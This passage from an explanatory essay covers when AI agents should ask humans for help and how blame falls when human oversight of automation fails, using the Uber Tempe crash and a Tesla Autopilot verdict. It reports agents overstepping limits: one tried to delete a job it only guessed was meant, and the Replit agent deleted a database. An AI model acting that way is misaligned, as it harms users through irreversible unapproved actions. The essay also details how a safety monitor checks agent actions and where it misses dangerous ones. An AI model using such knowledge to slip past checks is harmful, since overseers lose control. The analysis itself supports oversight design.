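Claude's own classification of these stops gives the most common reasons:

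| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent that lacks a password it needs has to stop, so deciding to ask for it takes little judgment. The benchmark mostly tests cases where the agent could have carried on with a plausible guess. Counting the questions agents ask doesn't show how often they guessed instead.

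### A second opinion before the agent acts

An agent that judges for itself when to ask for help may fail to ask when it should, because the misunderstanding that leads it to a wrong action can also make it confident in that action. When an Anthropic employee asked an agent to "cancel my job", the agent guessed that the job with the most similar name was the right one and tried to delete it without asking.

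In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks most of the agent's proposed actions, including most commands, but not reading files or editing the user's own project. The model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the model toward a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

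A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's March figures, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52 real dangerous actions in the test. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

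When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running where nobody can answer, it ends the run instead.

The limit of twenty could matter for long jobs. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, an agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions would be blocked about 20 times and call for its user. Few sessions come near the limit today. Anthropic reports that only about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include at least one block.

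The coding tool Cursor has a similar check, which can also open files to see what a command would run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats, so the person has few requests to answer. But neither Cursor's figures nor Gusto's measure how many questions the person should have received.

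A separate check and an agent's own judgment catch different errors:

| | Agent judges itself | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Can notice | That a fact is missing or a request is unclear | That an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked |
| Main weakness | Confident mistakes | Harmless-looking actions that are wrong |
| In the shop | Asks whether to merge two customers | Blocks an upload of the customer list to a public site |

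Neither the agent's questions nor the check would reliably stop the agent from matching addresses to customers by row number, because the agent doesn't detect a problem to ask about and the check treats the change as an ordinary edit. An owner who relies on escalation still has to test the result before using it, for instance by looking up a few customers whose addresses they know.

### Answering without context

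Someone who gets an escalated question is much like a driver who looks up after a takeover request. They have to work out what has happened before they can answer usefully, and they may have only the question to go on.

People leave out relevant facts even when they have them in front of them. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the person in charge in 79 sessions, with notes listing the facts the agent lacked. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same role omitted it in 7% of replies. Benchmarks that use simulated people, including HiL-Bench, may therefore make escalation look easier than it is.

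The omissions did less damage than one might expect from that figure. The agent could tell from a rejection that something was wrong, and after up to two revisions only 7.6% of the final plans were unworkable. But the participants were there to answer questions, whereas an owner at lunch may not stay for a second and third round. An agent that has already merged the records also cannot always revise its plan.

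It would help if the agent asked a better question. A person asked only "Merge duplicates?" may quickly say yes. The agent could instead report that 312 customers share an email address with someone else, show two examples, explain that merging would permanently combine their order histories, and recommend keeping them separate. It should also offer an answer such as "neither" or "show me more". More than a third of Claude Code's stops offer a choice between approaches, and a person without context may pick the best option listed without realising that all of them are wrong.

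### Ten agents and one person

Agents can together overload the person who answers them, even if each asks a reasonable number of questions. If ten agents each ask six questions an hour and each answer takes two minutes, the person has two hours of work every hour. The queue then grows, as it did for Waymo's cars in San Francisco. A shared problem, such as an expired password, can also make every agent ask at once.

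The escalation rule can account for this, because a question costs more when it delays others. If the cost of a question rises from $5 to $20 and an error would cost $200, the confidence an agent needs to act without asking drops from 97.5% to 90%, so an agent that is 95% sure should stop asking. A single agent has no information about the queue, so the software that coordinates the agents would have to supply the current price. It could also merge identical questions and put those that block the most work first. An overloaded person would then get fewer questions, but the agents would make more errors, so a company that wants to keep the original standard has to run fewer agents or add people.

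### What the agent should do while it waits

While it waits, the agent should stop any work that depends on the answer, continue with reversible work that does not, and leave everything in a usable state. The shop's agent can move the customers whose records are clear and set the duplicates aside.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, explain why working on a guess is costly. They define commitment as the share of an agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact, and assume that the agent cannot recover that work:

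*value of a late answer ≤ value of an immediate answer × (1 − commitment)*

If 60% of the actions depend on a guess about duplicates, the owner's answer is at most 40% as useful as it would have been at the start.

To measure this, the researchers gave agents incomplete instructions, let them work, and supplied the missing information at a set point. The table shows the share of short tasks (6 to 20 actions) that the agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

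| When the information arrived | Unclear goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Clarifying the goal near the start almost doubled the success rate, but it no longer helped by 70% of the way through the task. Late answers helped more in code repair, where clarifying the goal at 90% still gave 71% success, compared with 46% without it. In simulated office tasks, the timing of the clarification made no clear difference. The agents in all these tests kept working until the information came, so the losses come from acting on a guess and not from the delay itself. Pausing the affected work would have avoided many of them.

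Agents left to themselves tend to ask questions late. In 300 office-task sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the task, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Many gaps show up only when an agent explores, so it could first look through the files without changing anything, then ask the owner its questions before the owner leaves for lunch. The models tested are no longer current, but this remedy does not depend on the model.

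Some questions will still come up later, and they may go unanswered. The agent should not treat silence as consent. If a cautious option is easy for the owner to reverse, such as keeping both customers, the agent can take it and record the choice where the owner will see it. If every option is hard to reverse, the agent should restore a working state and end the run.

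## Who is blamed when the duty could not be performed

If the shop's agent wrongly merges hundreds of customer records, most people will blame the owner, who was supposed to be overseeing it, just as they would blame a driver whose Level 2 car hits a stationary lorry. But many other people in the same position would have missed the problem too. Whether the owner or the driver deserves the blame depends on what they could have done, who gave them the job, and what that person or company knew.

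### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who protect a system by absorbing the blame when it goes wrong, though they had limited control over it. Elish means more than ordinary scapegoating. When the nearest operator is blamed, the technology keeps its reputation for being faultless, and few people ask about the designers and managers.

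One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

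The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back.

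The operators at Three Mile Island acted on wrong information. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had enough height and time to recover, as Elish accepts, but two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. The operators seem to have the better excuse, although the pilots had not chosen to get so little practice at flying manually. Elish's evidence about public blame is fairly limited, since it is mainly selected headlines and quotations.

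The argument about aviation rules is stronger. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known of the fault, and that the public learned of the overdoses only after months of inquiry. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident.

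### When inability is an excuse

Elish writes about how people perceive blame. To show that the blame is unfair, one also needs a moral argument, such as this one:

1. People are blameworthy only for failing to do what they could reasonably have done.
2. Watching a reliable system for a long time is often more than people can reasonably do.
3. People who miss something on such a watch therefore often don't deserve the full blame.
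4. Those who assigned the watch could have known this and arranged the work differently.
5. They therefore deserve some of the blame.

The principle about ability needs an exception for people who caused their own inability. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is to blame for drinking before driving.

The claim about watching is based on averages. People miss more signals as a long watch goes on, but they still catch many, so the research cannot prove that a particular driver was unable to see a particular lorry. It is a better excuse for the drivers in ISO's test-track example who hit an obstacle while looking at the road than for a driver who was reading a message. Reading a message is a choice, even if boredom makes it more tempting.

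If most trained people in the same position would also have missed the hazard, the miss is weak evidence that this person was careless, and the conditions of the job deserve more scrutiny.

Excusing the watcher does not automatically make the employer guilty. Some accidents are nobody's fault, and in others two parties are each fully to blame. Whether the employer or manufacturer is to blame depends on what it knew and what else it could have done. Ignorance is a poor defence for a company that asks people to watch automation today, since Bainbridge described the problem in 1983.

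One argument for blaming the person is that they accepted the role and could have refused it or stopped. This argument is fairly strong for the owner of a Level 2 car, who can switch the feature off at any time and drive. It is weaker for an employee who would lose their job by refusing. Consent also counts for less if nobody has explained how quickly attention fades, because people tend to assume they will stay alert.

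Another reply is that some neglect is gross and easy to avoid. Even if nobody can watch perfectly for an hour, almost anyone can leave a film switched off. This justifies blaming a person who puts a film on, but it does not clear a company that expected people to put films on and failed to check.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over if necessary. In Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. This account draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

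| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
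| 0.2 | Sounds an alert that it will slow down | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches to manual mode because the operator has grabbed the wheel | Starts to steer |

The system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber intended the one-second delay to prevent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to act. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely.

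Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on. It avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Records showed that Vasquez's personal phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including once for 26 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

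Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Even someone watching the road might have lost some of that time waiting for the car to brake. But the vigilance decrement does little to excuse the operator, because the show was streaming from the start of the trip.

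The NTSB also found serious failings at Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which left one person with more to do and nobody to notice if they stopped watching. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

Uber had good reason to know that operators were using their phones. Wired reported that the company caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. There were probably others, given how rarely Uber checked. Two of the operators it fired said they would not have broken the rule with a second person in the car. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving lorry division emailed executives urging them to restore the second operator.

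After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, installed cameras that raised an alert when the operator looked away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It could have taken at least the first of these steps earlier, since it had used two operators before.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to address complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency investigates causes and does not assign blame, so the order of these findings does not rank who was more to blame.

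### One defendant

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee, NHPR reported.

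*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That question makes the duty sound harder than it was. The article classes the car as Level 3, but Uber was developing a Level 4 system and had told its operators to supervise it throughout. An operator who was supervising the car would have had seconds to respond.

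Vasquez fits Elish's term only in part. She could have done much more, and most trained operators would probably not have looked away for so long. But Uber's failings were also serious and avoidable, and the company faced no criminal charge. A person at fault can still be a moral crumple zone if blaming them makes others' failings easier to ignore.

### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

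Tesla usually defended itself by blaming the driver. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Florida case was different because the victims were bystanders who had not agreed to watch the system, so nobody could argue that they had accepted the risk by switching Autopilot on.

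In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make the driver's inattention possible, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims.

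A jury's percentages of fault have to add up to 100 because the court uses them to divide the compensation, but moral blame has no fixed total. McGee could be fully to blame for reaching for his phone, and Tesla could also be seriously to blame for selling a system that made this likely and did little to stop it.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business group, objects that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry.

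Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This is a weak moral argument, because whether a company deserves punishment depends on its own conduct, and a driver's larger share of the fault does not make that conduct any better. The foundation's other claim, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is relevant because it concerns Tesla's own conduct.

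### How the public divides blame

The Florida jury's split fits the findings of *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020). Participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both made errors, they put less blame on the machine.

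A missed hazard at Level 2 usually involves two errors, because neither the car nor the driver responds. The public is therefore most likely to overlook the car's part in these cases. Awad and colleagues warned that leaving safety standards to juries could result in too little pressure to fix faulty systems.

The $200 million award shows that a jury can also be severe with a manufacturer. But the Florida jurors spent a trial examining what Tesla had done, while participants in the experiment read short descriptions. Most people who hear about a crash are closer to the participants' position. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, long before investigators published their findings on Uber's software and staffing. The experiment measures only how people assign blame, so it does not show whether they do so fairly.

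### Blame at Level 3

At Level 3 the person has no duty to watch, so it is no longer fair to blame them for not watching. Blame depends mostly on the takeover request.

| What happened | Who is the first candidate for blame |
|---|---|
| The system missed a hazard and gave no alert | Manufacturer |
| A tyre burst and the person ignored it | Person, if they could have felt it and responded safely |
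| The request came too late for an ordinary user | Manufacturer |
| The request came in time and the person ignored it | Person, and also the manufacturer if the car then failed to do what it was designed to do |
| The person responded promptly but steered the wrong way | Unclear; it depends on the warning time and the situation |

The Tempe crash shows how much blame depends on the human's duty. The only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. If Vasquez had behaved identically in the same crash, but as the user of a finished Level 3 car, watching television would not have breached any duty, and nearly all of the blame would have fallen on the manufacturer.

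Any standard for responding "in time" has to allow for ordinary people who are slow. If a car gives seven seconds' warning and someone who was reading responds after eight, they were not necessarily careless, because takeover times vary widely. A manufacturer that sells to thousands of people should expect some of them to take that long.

A fixed deadline could therefore recreate the problem that Elish describes in aviation. If a Level 3 system counts as working correctly whenever it gives ten seconds' notice, only the person can be blamed when a handover fails after that, even at a confusing junction where most people would have struggled.

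Blame at Level 3 also depends on records that the manufacturer may control. Wired reported that investigators of the Tempe crash needed Uber's help to interpret data from its software. To support a claim that no alert sounded, a driver needs a log that someone other than the manufacturer can read.

### What a click on "approve" proves

Elish recounts a 2015 Tesla proposal that drivers use the indicator to confirm each automatic lane change the car suggested, much as the user of an AI agent confirms a command. The driver could check the mirrors first, but the user may have nothing to check the command against.

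An approval log shows that somebody using the account accepted a prompt, but not whether that person read it, understood it or could have foreseen the result. If the chained shell script that Zhong and colleagues describe had also deleted a file, the click would have been poor evidence that the user had agreed to the deletion.

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a developer who does the same at work has made a mistake but has probably not been unusually careless. Now that Anthropic has published those results, the company that designed the prompts, or the employer that relies on them, has less excuse for treating approval as a dependable safeguard.

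Approvers bear more responsibility when the question is specific and they can see the relevant facts. The Waymo agent who answered "No" to a car's question about an active school bus had been trained for the work, and the question was clear. But a fair judgement would also need to account for what the agent could see, how many other requests they were handling and how long they had been on shift.

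Sometimes the important decision comes before any click, as in the Replit incident. The person or company that set the overly broad permissions is a better candidate for blame than whoever was using the agent when it deleted the database. A user who switches off all permission checks is responsible for that choice, much as a drunk driver is responsible for drinking. The developer shares the responsibility if its prompts were so frequent that people could hardly work with them on.

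Refusal also has to be a realistic option. A company might assign one employee to approve hundreds of agent actions a day and discipline anyone who falls behind. The employee's name would be on every approval, but the company would have made careful review impossible. If a bad action got through, the company would deserve most of the blame, just as it would if a driver crashed during a 20-hour shift it had assigned.

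The shop owner has more freedom, because they can take their time before answering. An owner who approves a merge after reading that it will permanently combine the order histories of 312 customers is responsible for the result. If the prompt was only "Merge duplicates?", the owner is at fault for answering without asking what that meant, and the developer is at fault for letting the agent make a permanent change after a two-word prompt.
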